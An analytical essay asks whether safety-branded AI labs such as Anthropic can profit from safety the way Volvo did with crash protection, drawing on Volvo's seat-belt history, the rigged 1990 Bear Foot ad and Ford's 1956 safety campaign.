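# Apple's privacy, Volvo's crash safety, and what they predict for safety-branded AI labs

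## What the comparison claims

Some companies use protection of the customer as a selling point. Volvo built its name on cars that keep their occupants alive in a crash. Apple sells the iPhone partly on privacy, against rivals that earn much of their money from advertising. Several AI developers now make a similar pitch about safety. A safety-branded lab is an AI developer that presents safety as a main reason it exists and a main reason to choose it over its rivals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example. Its leaders also claim that the market will reward the careful lab, and that the reward will make AI safer in general.

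At WIRED's Big Interview event, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, argued that customers do not ask for a less safe product, and she compared publishing a model's failures to a carmaker publishing its crash tests. On this analogy, buyers who see the crash footage conclude that somebody checked the car's safety, and they trust the maker more for showing them. Anthropic's equivalent of the footage is the system card, the report a lab publishes with a model on its capabilities, risks and tests, including the ways testers got the model to misbehave.

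Her point about less safe products is weaker than it seems. Nobody asks for a less safe car either, but people buy one all the time because it costs less or has more room in the back. A preference for safety that matters only when everything else is equal can decide between similar products, but it won't fund much testing. Jack Clark, another co-founder, made the stronger claim to Perrigo for *Inside Anthropic*, TIME's 2024 profile of the company: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money." He called this Anthropic's essential bet.

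Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It was worth around $2 trillion after its first day of trading that November, as the same paper reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It is much harder to say how much of this is due to safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, called safety "a persuasive selling point" for business customers but attributed Claude's success with them largely to better performance, above all at writing code.

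### Which labs count

Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company's page about itself, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, opens by describing it as "an AI safety and research company". Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, also describes it as a public benefit corporation. That status obliges it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

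Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in 2024. They announced that their first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI well beyond human ability, and that they would do nothing else before then. Under that plan, the lab has no customers to charge extra for safety. It pitches itself to investors and researchers instead, so the Volvo comparison barely applies.

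OpenAI belongs on the list for its early years. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's vice president of research when he left. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalled that OpenAI was founded on claims that it would build the technology in the right way, and said he and his co-founders came to feel that its leaders were not taking this seriously. OpenAI's leaders would presumably give a different account. OpenAI still publishes safety rules and system cards, but by the end of 2025 it was mainly a mass-market company with 800 million weekly users.

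### Three ideas the argument borrows

Differentiation means winning customers by being different in a way they value, rather than by being cheaper. A bakery that ferments its dough overnight can charge people who care about bread twice the supermarket's price, but it loses everyone else. The advantage lasts only while the supermarket can't or won't do the same. One difference between AI labs that may not last is whether a model does what the user asked. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that this "shouldn't really be a massive enterprise differentiator", though for now it is. Once every lab's model follows instructions, labs will need that reliability to compete, and nobody will pay extra for it.

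A business-model gap is the difference between what a promise costs the firm that makes it and what it would cost a rival that earns its money another way. A financial adviser who charges by the hour loses nothing by promising never to accept commission from fund managers, but one who lives on commission would have to give up his income to match her. Apple has this kind of advantage over advertising-funded rivals, and Dario Amodei claims something similar for Anthropic. He told Kahn that consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make products addictive, while a lab that sells to businesses has no such reason. His argument is plausible for addictive chatbots but much less clear for dangerous capabilities, because testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon presumably costs an advertising-funded lab about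 as much as it costs Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI also earn some of their money in the same way. Figures they gave investors in 2025 put revenue from selling other businesses direct access to their models at $3.1 billion for Anthropic and $2.9 billion for OpenAI.

A credence quality is one that a buyer cannot judge even after using the product, and must take on trust or on an expert's word. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. The usual example is a repair in which a mechanic replaces a part, the car runs well, and the owner never learns whether the old part was fine. Crash protection is close to a credence quality, since most owners never have a crash that would test it. Unlike the mechanic, who knows whether the part was worn, an AI lab does not fully know what its own model can do. Dario Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that a lab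 can test a model in advance, but "there's no way to be sure" what it will do, and that nobody truly knows a model's abilities until a million people have used it. Anthropic also warned investors that emergent capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

### What labs sell under the name of safety

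The word "safety" covers at least four different goods, and they do not all protect the same people. Buyer safety protects the paying customer, as when a car protects its occupants or a model does not leak the customer's data. Third-party safety protects people other than the customer, such as pedestrians or the public exposed to a dangerous AI system.

| What the lab offers | What it looks like in use | Whom it protects |
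| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable output | The model follows instructions and rarely invents facts | The buyer |
| Protection of the customer's data | Company secrets stay inside the company | The buyer |
| Refusal to assist misuse | The model declines to explain how to make a weapon | Mostly third parties, sometimes the buyer |
| Prevention of catastrophe | The lab holds back a model it cannot control | Everyone, whether or not they buy |

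Refusal is hard to classify because it protects the customer in some cases and other people in others. Kahn reports that many business customers find Claude harder to push into bad behaviour, such as giving bioweapon instructions, leaking company secrets or producing hate speech. Only the leaked secrets are plainly the customer's own problem. Hate speech from a company's chatbot hurts the people it targets and also embarrasses the company. Bioweapon instructions threaten strangers, and refusing to give them can even inconvenience a legitimate customer. Amodei's example was a student who says he needs help with a plasmid for a virology class. The model has to assess whether the claim is true, and it will sometimes turn away a real student. Amodei's answer is to keep the range of forbidden tasks very narrow, so that the model stays commercially useful.

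Preventing a catastrophe is different again, because buying from the careful lab does not take the buyer out of danger. Anthropic warns in its share filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the Hindustan Times reported. A bank that picks Claude faces those risks just as much as a bank that picks a rival's model. Each customer therefore has a reason to let others pay for safety, unlike a car buyer choosing a stronger frame.

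Critics also dispute the emphasis. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always cared too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary errors and present-day harm, and that it used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic wrote at length for investors and said little about the risks to everybody else. The focus is expected, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. He wants a second document, addressed to the public.

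### The six premises

The claim that commercial reward makes AI safer needs more steps than its defenders usually spell out.

1. Enough buyers will pay for safety, in money or by giving up some other quality.
2. Buyers can tell which lab is safer.
3. Rivals cannot match the claim cheaply.
4. What buyers pay for also protects people who are not buyers.
5. Rivals raise their own standards in response.
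6. The leader keeps its promise when keeping it is expensive.

If all six hold, commercial reward makes the lab safer and, through its rivals, the industry.

If buyers will pay for safety, can judge it, and cannot get it cheaply elsewhere, the lab has a valuable brand. That alone does not show how anyone outside the sale is affected. The brand could also succeed with corporate customers but fail with the general public. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that Anthropic's warnings reassure engineers, investors and corporate customers while making the general public more afraid of AI, including Claude.

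Selling safety to buyers protects everyone else only if the same work makes the product safer for both groups. Amodei told Kahn that he found "synergies" between safety research and what businesses want, which is reasonable for some work. A method that makes a model stick to its operator's instructions is useful to an insurance company and would also matter a great deal in a far more powerful system. But Anthropic also removes some scientific papers on dangerous viruses from its training data, and it is hard to see how that benefits the insurance company. Amodei does not leave such cases to the market. He told Perrigo that Anthropic runs its business mostly like any other, and that its legal structure lets it do the right thing by "people outside the market transaction who didn't consent to that transaction". If so, Anthropic's governance protects outsiders where sales do not, and the precedents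 of Volvo and Apple are less relevant.

Two premises in the list are also in tension. A lab profits from its safety brand while rivals find the brand expensive to copy, but the industry gets safer only when they copy it. Anthropic calls this hoped-for copying a "race to the top". Both premises can be true if rivals follow after a delay, if they copy only the cheap parts, or if regulators turn the leader's practice into law. In each case the leader's advantage is temporary or partial, so the lab has to keep finding new and costly ways to be safer.

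Whether competitors copy safety measures matters more in AI than it did for cars. Volvo's customers would have had safer cars even if other carmakers had ignored its example, but if one lab releases a model that helps somebody start an epidemic, a careful lab's customers can catch the disease too. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the wider industry may not adopt measures similar to its own, leaving risks that its approach may not fully mitigate.

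The promise to hold firm under pressure has the least outside support. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies AI, told Perrigo that the labs' voluntary commitments were "a process that could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". After the share sale, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. Customers can punish a broken promise only if they notice it, so this premise depends heavily on whether they can tell which labs are safer.

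Even if each of the six conditions had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 26% of the time. The 80% is made up, and the conditions are surely not independent, because buyers who can judge safety would make several of the others more likely. A partial result would still be useful, since a lab whose customers pay for data protection does protect their data, even if no rival follows.

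None of this requires the lab to mean well. At the Council on Foreign Relations, the moderator, Mike Froman, put to Amodei the cynic's view that "mission first" is all marketing. Amodei answered largely with unprofitable decisions. Anthropic had funded a team studying the inner workings of models for about four years without commercial return, and it had held back the first Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT took the market. He was right to pick such examples, because a profitable safety measure is weak evidence of motive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sincere lab would adopt a profitable measure 95% of the time and a cynical lab 90% of the time. An observer who starts at even odds and sees the measure adopted should move only to about 51% for sincerity. If the measure loses money, and the sincere lab would adopt it 60% of the time and the cynical lab 10%, the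 same observer should move to about 86%. A profitable measure may still last as long as it stays profitable, since a cynical lab has the same reason to keep it. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down to investors its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, the filing is poor evidence of motive in either direction. Even if Khlaaf is right about the veneer, Anthropic would still guard its customers' secrets for as long as a leak would lose it their contracts.

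## How Volvo came to stand for crash safety

A Volvo buyer in the 1960s had no good way to check whether the car would protect her in a crash, because no government agency published crash ratings yet. Volvo was also a small Swedish firm that had only started shipping cars to the United States in 1955. It still became the carmaker people associate most with safety. That reputation came from one very good piece of engineering and several decades of research and advertising, including some faked ads.

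Volvo's histories put the beginning earlier. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* quotes a 1936 sales handbook: "The fundamental principle for all construction work is and must therefore be, safety." (Volvo Group now makes trucks and no longer owns Volvo Cars, but the two companies share this history.) The quote shows what the founders wanted their salesmen to say, but it is weak evidence of what buyers thought. In 1944 Volvo introduced the PV 444, a small car with a laminated windscreen and a safety cage, a stiff frame around the passengers, according to a company list that the Volvo Owners Club reproduces. Swedes placed 2,300 orders in two weeks, but according to Volvo Cars' *Iconic cars* they saw the car as a promise of prosperity after the war.

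### Bohlin's belt

In 1958 Volvo's president, Gunnar Engellau, hired Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab. According to Volvo Cars' company history *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, one of Engellau's relatives had died in a road accident partly because of the shortcomings of a two-point belt.

A two-point belt is a single strap with an anchor at each end. The lap version holds the hips but lets the chest and head swing forward into the steering wheel. The diagonal version, for which Volvo had been fitting anchorages since 1957, held the chest, but its buckle sat level with the ribcage and could injure the organs underneath. Most people knew very little about crashes. A frontal collision is over in a few hundredths of a second, but a 1955 book, quoted by Volvo (1999) in a press text for the new belt's fortieth anniversary, advised front passengers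 to slide off the seat before a collision and press an arm and their head against the dashboard.

Other inventors had already combined a chest strap with a lap strap. In *Safety belt*, the American version of his patent, Bohlin wrote that the usual design passed much of the load on the chest strap to the backrest of the seat and pushed down on the wearer's spine. Even in a fairly slow collision, the backrest could bend forward or the whole seat could come off its fastenings. This is unsurprising, since a 75-kilogram driver who stops from 50 km/h over half a metre pulls on the belt with an average force of about 14,500 newtons, roughly the weight of a tonne and a half.

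Bohlin's belt is anchored at three points on the car's floor or frame rather than to the seat. One continuous strap starts behind the shoulder and to one side, crosses the chest to a buckle low down by the opposite hip, slides through a loop there, and returns across the hip bones to the floor on the side where it started. From the front, the strap forms a V with its point at the buckle. The load falls on the ribcage and pelvis, which can take it, and the strap stays in position when the body pulls on it. Because the strap slides through the loop, the wearer can fasten both halves with one buckle, using one hand.

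Roger Griswold and Hugh de Haven patented a three-point belt before Bohlin did. They applied for an American patent in 1951 and received it in 1955, and the file of Bohlin's patent cites it. They intended the belt for dentists' chairs and operating tables as well as vehicles, according to a passage quoted by Suiter Swantz IP, a law firm. Volvo Cars calls the Griswold belt a Y-type and says that the V shape of Bohlin's belt was the crucial difference. In a Y the straps meet on the body, so a hard pull on the shoulder strap can presumably drag the lap strap off the hips.

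The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says the office was unsure whether Bohlin's design was new, because another three-point belt already existed. Even Volvo Cars describes the design as "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation". According to the Volvo Group, somebody presented a prototype to Volvo in the 1950s and the company gave it to Bohlin to perfect. The popular claim that Volvo invented the three-point belt is therefore a bit too generous. Bohlin made the version that worked well enough, and that people found easy enough to use, for carmakers to build it in.

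Volvo made the belt standard in the front seats of the Amazon and the PV 544, first for Nordic buyers. Volvo and the Swedish patent office both date this to 1959. The German Patent and Trade Mark Office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted* gives 1958 as the year the PV 544 went on sale with the belt. That may be a confusion with the patent application, which Volvo filed in Sweden that August.

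### Did Volvo give the patent away?

The most famous part of the story is that Volvo let every other carmaker use the belt for free. This is probably true in substance, but there is less evidence for it than you would expect from how often people repeat it.

Volvo Cars says the company made the patent available "immediately", and the Volvo Group says other makers could use the design for free. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a biography from an MIT programme that honours inventors, puts the decision around 1963, when all new Volvos had front belts. The two patent offices, which have no reason to favour Volvo, don't mention a free licence in their histories of the belt. Volvo's own 1999 anniversary text, headed "For the benefit of mankind", doesn't mention one either.

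The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction checked a popular version of the story, in which Volvo said the belt "had more value as a free life-saving tool than something to profit from". The site traced those words to a British car retailer's 2013 article. It still judged the underlying claim well documented, but its sources are press retrospectives and a Volvo release from 2009, half a century after the event. None of these accounts cites a licence, board minute or public notice from the time.

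The story could still be true despite that gap, because a company can open a patent by never suing anyone, which leaves no paperwork. Other makers knew about the design, since a 1966 Ford patent for a safety harness cites Bohlin's, though the citation doesn't show the terms of use. The absence of any well-known royalty dispute also fits Volvo's account. Nobody seems to have established when Volvo decided to open the patent, or whether it made a formal decision at all.

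It is also unclear how much Volvo gave up. The American patent dates from July 1962 and would have run until 1979 under the seventeen-year term. If Volvo had charged fifty cents a car (an invented figure) on the ten million or so cars Americans bought in a typical year of the 1970s, it would have earned about $5 million a year. But a rival could have pointed to Griswold's belt and fought the patent in court, and a small importer might well have lost. Volvo also had something to gain from seeing belts in other companies' cars, because its own customers distrusted belts, so opening the patent may have been good business as well as generous.

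### From a belt to a reputation

The belt didn't help sell Volvo's cars at first. Volvo Cars admits that customers resisted it, partly because they had found older belts awkward. American buyers had already ignored optional belts from another manufacturer in the 1950s, and Volvo's 1999 text cites a *MAD* magazine joke that a seat belt was useful for holding shopping bags in place. Before introducing its belt in the United States in 1963, Volvo ran sled tests and trial impacts on every belt then available, and its own performed best. Volvo had fitted rear anchorages since 1958, but by its own account it didn't convince the public to use rear belts until 1967.

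In 1965 Volvo's dealers gave Bohlin a prize for the seat, as the best "sales-enhancing attribute" of the previous year. Five years after the belt's launch, they apparently thought comfort was what brought customers in.

Volvo's advantage came to depend as much on knowledge as on hardware. Bohlin helped set up teams of engineers and other specialists to investigate real accidents, and he later ran the company's Traffic Accident Research Group. In 1967 he presented an analysis of 28,000 accidents at the Stapp conference, an annual meeting of crash researchers. According to Lemelson-MIT, he reported that the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%, and the paper helped persuade the American government to require such belts. The US road safety agency later estimated that the belts reduce deaths by at least 45%. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove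 that Volvo exaggerated. Volvo's figure was more flattering, but publishing it at least let other engineers challenge it.

Volvo continued to study injuries, and this led to more safety features. It introduced rear-facing child seats in the 1960s. Margit Engellau, the wife of Volvo's president, was a physiotherapist who kept treating patients with suspected whiplash, and she raised it with her husband. Headrests became standard in Volvos in 1970. Bohlin began working on side impacts in the 1970s, and Volvo introduced the resulting side-impact protection system in 1991 and a seat that reduces whiplash in 1998. All of these features protect people inside the car, so a buyer paid for her own family's safety.

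American advertising turned this into a brand image. The New York agency Scali, McCabe, Sloves took the account in about 1967 and kept it for 23 years. The print ads collected in Hagerty's *10 fantastic vintage Volvo ads* promoted durability as well as safety, and presented boxy, predictable cars as a good thing. By 1974 the United States was Volvo's biggest market. In Jalopnik's *How Volvo Lost The Plot*, Eric Friedman, whose agency later worked for Volvo, describes the typical customer of the late 1980s as a new parent or college professor who felt obliged to at least look at a Volvo.

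It is hard to name the year in which safety became the official core of Volvo's brand. Mats Urde, the marketing scholar who has studied the question most closely, used interviews and internal strategy documents from Volvo in *Core value-based corporate brand building*, and returned to the company to study how its brand changed in *The brand core and its management over time* (2016). A summary of that later work, *Getting to the heart of Volvo's brand* (2016), describes the core as "surprisingly stable" while the company added new ways of thinking around it. That fits a gradual build-up better than a single founding moment. An undated statement from Volvo Cars lists safety, environmental care and quality as its historic values and adds that safety has had "the greatest impact so far". Officially, then, safety was one of several values, and advertising and the public probably narrowed Volvo's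 image to it. This had clearly happened by the late 1980s, because Volvo's advertising agency was willing to base a whole campaign on safety.

### The Bear Foot advertisement

Volvo's American advertising agency wanted to film a monster truck driving over a row of cars and crushing all of them except the Volvo. William Hoover, a senior vice president of Volvo's American arm, later said that this had really happened at an event in Vermont in September 1988. The agency and a production company filmed their version in Austin, Texas, on June 12, 1990. A truck called Bear Foot drove over the roofs of about ten cars and a Volvo 240 station wagon, and flattened everything except the Volvo. According to Baue's *Volvo Cars of North America*, the voice-over quoted the driver: "I tried everything. The darn thing just wouldn't give." The campaign's slogan was "A car you can believe in".

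The crew had rigged the cars. The Texas attorney general, Jim Mattox, got a tip, investigated and sued. According to the Deseret News, he found that the crew had reinforced the roofs of three second-hand Volvos with wooden beams and later with steel. On the other cars, the crew had removed the pillars that hold up the roof. A two-page print advertisement then showed the intact Volvo among the wrecks of what looked like two Fords, an Audi, a Dodge and a Plymouth. Mattox also said that no car-crushing exhibition had taken place in Austin and that the advertising people had staged the whole event. Friedman remembers a shoot before a real show, with the audience already seated and some of them watching the crew modify the cars. Mattox's version seems safer to rely on, because he investigated the case and Friedman worked for the advertisers.

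The commercial had been running on national cable television since October 8. Within about a month Volvo withdrew it, agreed to a court judgment and paid Texas $316,250 to cover the investigation. It apologised in 19 Texas newspapers, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*. Hoover called the advertisements "pretty outrageous" and said the company had learned of the modifications only about a week before. He also argued that the commercial dramatised a real event. Mattox replied that a "dramatization" label would not have made it legal in Texas.

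Volvo said that the crew had changed the cars for safety reasons, and the agency said that it had not approved the changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Agency Steps Down Over Ad Flap* (1990). A week after the story broke, the agency resigned the account, which was worth $40 million a year and was by far its largest. In 1991 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising in the US, required Volvo and the agency to pay $150,000 each, though neither admitted guilt. This was the first time the commission had made an advertising agency pay for a deceptive advertisement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo, Agency Fined $150,000 Each for TV Ad*.

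Volvo paid Texas and the commission a combined $466,250, about four days of its advertising budget. The agency suffered more at first, including layoffs, but by early 1992 it had won Mercedes-Benz's American account, worth $90 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mercedes-Benz Switches Ad Agencies* (1992).

The larger risk was to Volvo's reputation. Ivan Preston, an advertising professor at the University of Wisconsin, warned that a company in Volvo's position stays "stuck with a reputation for lying" even after it starts telling the truth. Volvo kept its safety message but changed the evidence for it. Its next commercials, which aired within weeks, used statistics from the Highway Loss Data Institute, which compiles insurers' claims records.

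The Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Makes Smash Return* described the elaborate precautions that Volvo's new agency took when it filmed a real crash in 1991. Crew members signed statements that they had used no tricks. Two Los Angeles Dodgers employees, who normally timed fastballs with radar guns, checked that the cars hit at 30 miles per hour. The crew even left the spare tyres and jacks in the boots. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that most government tests ran at 35 miles per hour, and that a side impact would have been a better demonstration than a rear one, since side crashes killed three times as many people. Any safety demonstration designed by the seller has this problem, because the seller picks the test even if everything in it is genuine.

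Volvo's sales seem to have recovered, judging by annual totals. Friedman gives American sales of 90,000 cars in 1990 and 139,000 in 2004. Volvo's advertising spending rose from $40 million to $94 million over the same period, or from about $440 to about $680 per car, and inflation explains most of the per-car increase. Volvo also had new models and rounder, more fashionable designs, so the growth doesn't show that buyers forgave the fake or even remembered it. But it is evidence against the idea that one exposed lie destroys a safety brand. My best guess is that the brand survived because the lie concerned a monster truck, while the cars' record in ordinary crashes was real and insurers had data on it.

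Someone with inside knowledge reported the deception to an official who had the power to investigate. Buyers could hardly have uncovered it from a television commercial. Ditlow thought that carmakers could get away with almost any advertising claim, and that Volvo got caught only because this one was so flagrant.

### How the lead narrowed

Friedman recalls that during the 1990s, while Volvo was repairing its reputation, every carmaker began to advertise airbags, anti-lock brakes and safety cages. Volvo and its new agency considered dropping safety but decided to push it harder. They featured people from the "Volvo Saved My Life" club, owners who credited the car with their survival. This was a clever way to sell protection that most buyers would never test, because they could hear from someone who had. But the evidence was very selective, because people who died in Volvos couldn't join and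 survivors of crashes in other cars had no equivalent club.

Independent crash tests gave buyers a better way to compare cars, but in time they also removed much of Volvo's advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, began grading cars in a frontal offset crash in 1995. Carmakers redesigned their cars around the test until nearly every new model earned the top grade, so the grade no longer separated a Volvo from a cheaper family car. In 2012 the institute added a harder test, in which only a narrow strip of the car's front hits the barrier. The Volvo S60 was one of two cars in the first group of eleven to get the top grade. Other makers then redesigned for that test too, so Volvo's lead lasted a few years at most.

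Ford bought Volvo's car business in 1999 for about $6 billion. According to Friedman, Ford's marketing people thought safety was of no interest as a selling point and tried to position Volvo against BMW, Audi and Mercedes. American sales fell to 54,000 by 2010, the year Ford sold the company to the Chinese carmaker Geely for $1.3 billion. Friedman blames the abandoned safety message, but by his own dates Ford's people had taken over by 2001 and sales didn't peak until 2004. He also says Ford gave Volvo too little money for new models, and the financial crisis began in 2008. Either could explain most of the fall.

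Subaru's success is better evidence that Volvo lost something specific. Fortune (2015) reported that American buyers who wanted a rugged, sensible foreign car increasingly chose Subarus, which outsold Volvos ten to one in the United States. Friedman noticed that Subaru was advertising with stories of people who had survived terrible crashes in its cars, much as Volvo once had. Volvo's American marketing chief, Bodil Erikson, told Fortune that the brand wasn't damaged, but that "we've fallen out of mind." People still knew what Volvo stood for, but only about 57,000 Americans bought one in 2014.

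One of Volvo's most successful promotions of that period had nothing to do with safety. AutoTrader.ca (2025) describes a Super Bowl campaign that cost the company its agency's monthly retainer and one XC60, a mid-sized sport utility vehicle. Sales of the XC60 rose 70% the next month. One month's jump in sales of one model is weak evidence of what sustains a brand, but it does suggest that Volvo lacked attention more than trust. Volvo's marketers seem to have had doubts about the safety story too. WARC's *Or by*, a case study of a later campaign that returned to safety, describes the old story as one that "seemed to have run out of road".

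### Volvo's position today

Volvo no longer leads in crash safety, but people still associate it with safety. AutoTrader.ca reported in November 2025 that students answer "safety" when the subject is Volvo. The company has also grown, though much of the growth came from outside the market where it built its reputation. It sold 466,000 cars worldwide in 2014, a record that Fortune attributed to China, and aimed to sell 800,000 a year by 2020. It sold about 763,000 in 2024, its best year, and fewer in 2025.

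Volvo has also changed what it claims. In the Bear Foot commercial, the Volvo beat a row of named rivals. A later pledge, that nobody would die or be seriously injured in a new Volvo by 2020, made no comparison with other carmakers and covered only the people inside the car. Volvo Cars now describes the EX90, a large electric model, as "designed to be our safest Volvo Car yet". That compares the car only with older Volvos, so it can be true even if several competitors are just as safe.

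Volvo launched the EX90 with a lidar, a laser sensor above the windscreen that maps the road ahead, and promoted it as a safety feature. It stopped fitting the lidar from the 2026 model year, blaming the supplier, Luminar, for failing to meet its contract. The car kept its cameras and radar, so a buyer would struggle to work out how much protection it lost, and Volvo is best placed to know.

In December 2025, other owners brought a class action in New Jersey over equipment their cars still have. They allege that Volvo marketed its cars as safe while the rear-view camera display malfunctioned and disappeared. Truth in Advertising's *Rear-View Displays in Volvo Vehicles* lists the case as pending.

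## Whether safety sells: Ford, crash ratings and airlines

Volvo found enough safety-minded buyers to keep a small carmaker in business, but its history doesn't show how many people in the whole market would choose a car for its safety. For decades, American carmakers usually said that hardly any would. They repeated the saying that "safety doesn't sell" and cited Ford's 1956 models as proof.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

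Ronan (1979) re-examined the episode in *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Ford had been researching crash injuries since 1951. Its engineers compared 81 crashes of cars with seat belts to 81 similar crashes of cars without them, and found about 60% less injury with belts. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, decided to make safety a selling point. The 1956 Fords came with stronger door latches, a plastic-backed mirror that was less likely to scatter glass, and a steering wheel with a deep-set hub that collapsed slowly under the driver's weight. Buyers could also order dashboard padding and seat belts.

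Ford left the belts optional because putting five in every car would have cost more than $37.5 million and because the public didn't trust them. Many people believed it was better to be thrown clear of a crash, though researchers at Cornell University had just found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Nash, a smaller carmaker, had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and reported a year later that owners had used only 1,000 of them.

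Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it for safety. It sent dealers brochures with photographs of crashed Fords next to crashed Chevrolets. On live television, a crane lifted a car by a seat belt.

Demand for the belts surprised Ford. McNamara told Congress that buckle makers, who mostly supplied aircraft, were used to orders of about 50 a month when Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day. Ford reported that one buyer in seven ordered belts in the first year and 45% ordered padding. By comparison, only 4% of buyers chose power steering when Ford introduced it in 1953. Ronan also gives a lower figure for belts, 11.2% of 1956 Fords, and doesn't explain the difference. Some orders may have gone unfilled during the shortage, but that is a guess. Even 11.2% is well above the 5 to 7% that he estimates, as an upper limit, for the whole industry.

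General Motors, which sold half the cars in America, opposed belts. It refused to help pay for Cornell's crash research, and its engineering vice-president said that belts "just define where you will fold under pressure". Its safety engineer cited experiments in which researchers dropped drugged dogs in a cage, strapped in with window-washers' belts across their stomachs. GM began offering belts as an option in late 1955, once Ford was advertising them, but it also objected that talk of crashes would take the fun out of driving and hurt sales of every car. According to Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to complain, and others lobbied former GM men who now worked at Ford. Ronan relies on Nader for this.

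In late January 1956 Ford's management told its public relations department to play safety down. New advertisements appeared in March, and by late summer they mentioned only styling, horsepower and speed.

### What Ford's sales can show

The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* gives the traditional verdict that selling safety "did not mean increased car sales". Ronan's registration figures show that it didn't lead to a collapse either. Ford's share of new cars rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Ford's factory sales fell by a quarter, but so did the whole industry's.

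Ronan concludes that safety was "very marketable", but his own numbers make that hard to accept as it stands. The safety campaign ran for only about six months, and Ford's market share was lower during those months than after them. Early in 1956 it was around 27%, against 53.5% for GM. By the end of the model year, after Ford had gone back to advertising horsepower, Ford's share was about 28.5% and GM's was about 51%. Ronan points out that car sales usually pick up later in the year, but a seasonal rise helps every carmaker, so it doesn't explain a gain in share. In 1957, with styling and performance advertising and no new safety features, Ford's share rose again, to 30.4%.

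None of this proves that safety hurt Ford. GM had restyled the Chevrolet for 1956 and Ford had barely changed its cars, so Ford might have done much worse without the campaign. Some officials in the Ford Division claimed it had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected. McNamara also released a questionnaire in which 14% of 1956 Ford buyers called safety their most important reason. That would be about 206,000 of the division's 1.47 million customers, so the officials may have based their claim on the questionnaire. Some of those people would have bought a Ford anyway.

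Whether 14% counts as failure depends a lot on the size of the company. About 206,000 buyers put safety first, more than the number of cars Volvo sold in the United States in 2004, its peak year there. A small maker could do very well selling only to them, but Ford also had to please the other 86%, and its managers judged the campaign by whether it beat Chevrolet. So the first premise, that enough buyers will pay for safety, can be true for a niche company and false for a market leader.

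### When somebody else does the testing

A Ford buyer in 1955 had to take Ford's word for almost all of its safety claims. The claims were broadly right. Cornell's researchers later found that the new latches reduced door openings in accidents by up to 60% and that the new steering wheel halved chest injuries, but those results came from crashes that happened after the first customers had chosen their cars.

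Seat belts were even harder to judge. The number of companies making them rose from about eight to 125 once carmakers began offering them, and nobody had set a standard for belts in cars. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, tested 39 brands. It rejected 26 of them, some for broken buckles or torn stitching, so a buyer had a good chance of getting a belt that would fail. The rejects included belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac dealers sold as options.

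Regular crash ratings began to solve this problem in the 1990s. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) describes the two American systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, awards up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) grades each of its tests as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives the best cars a "Top Safety Pick" award. In its side-impact test, a 1,500-kilogram barrier hits the car at 50 kilometres an hour. Engineers measure how far the pillar between the doors has moved towards the driver's seat, and take readings from several parts of the dummy. The worst reading for each body region sets that region's grade. A buyer can read the one-word grade without understanding any of this. Carmakers also can't choose the test, whereas Volvo's advertising people chose their own when they rigged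 the Bear Foot commercial.

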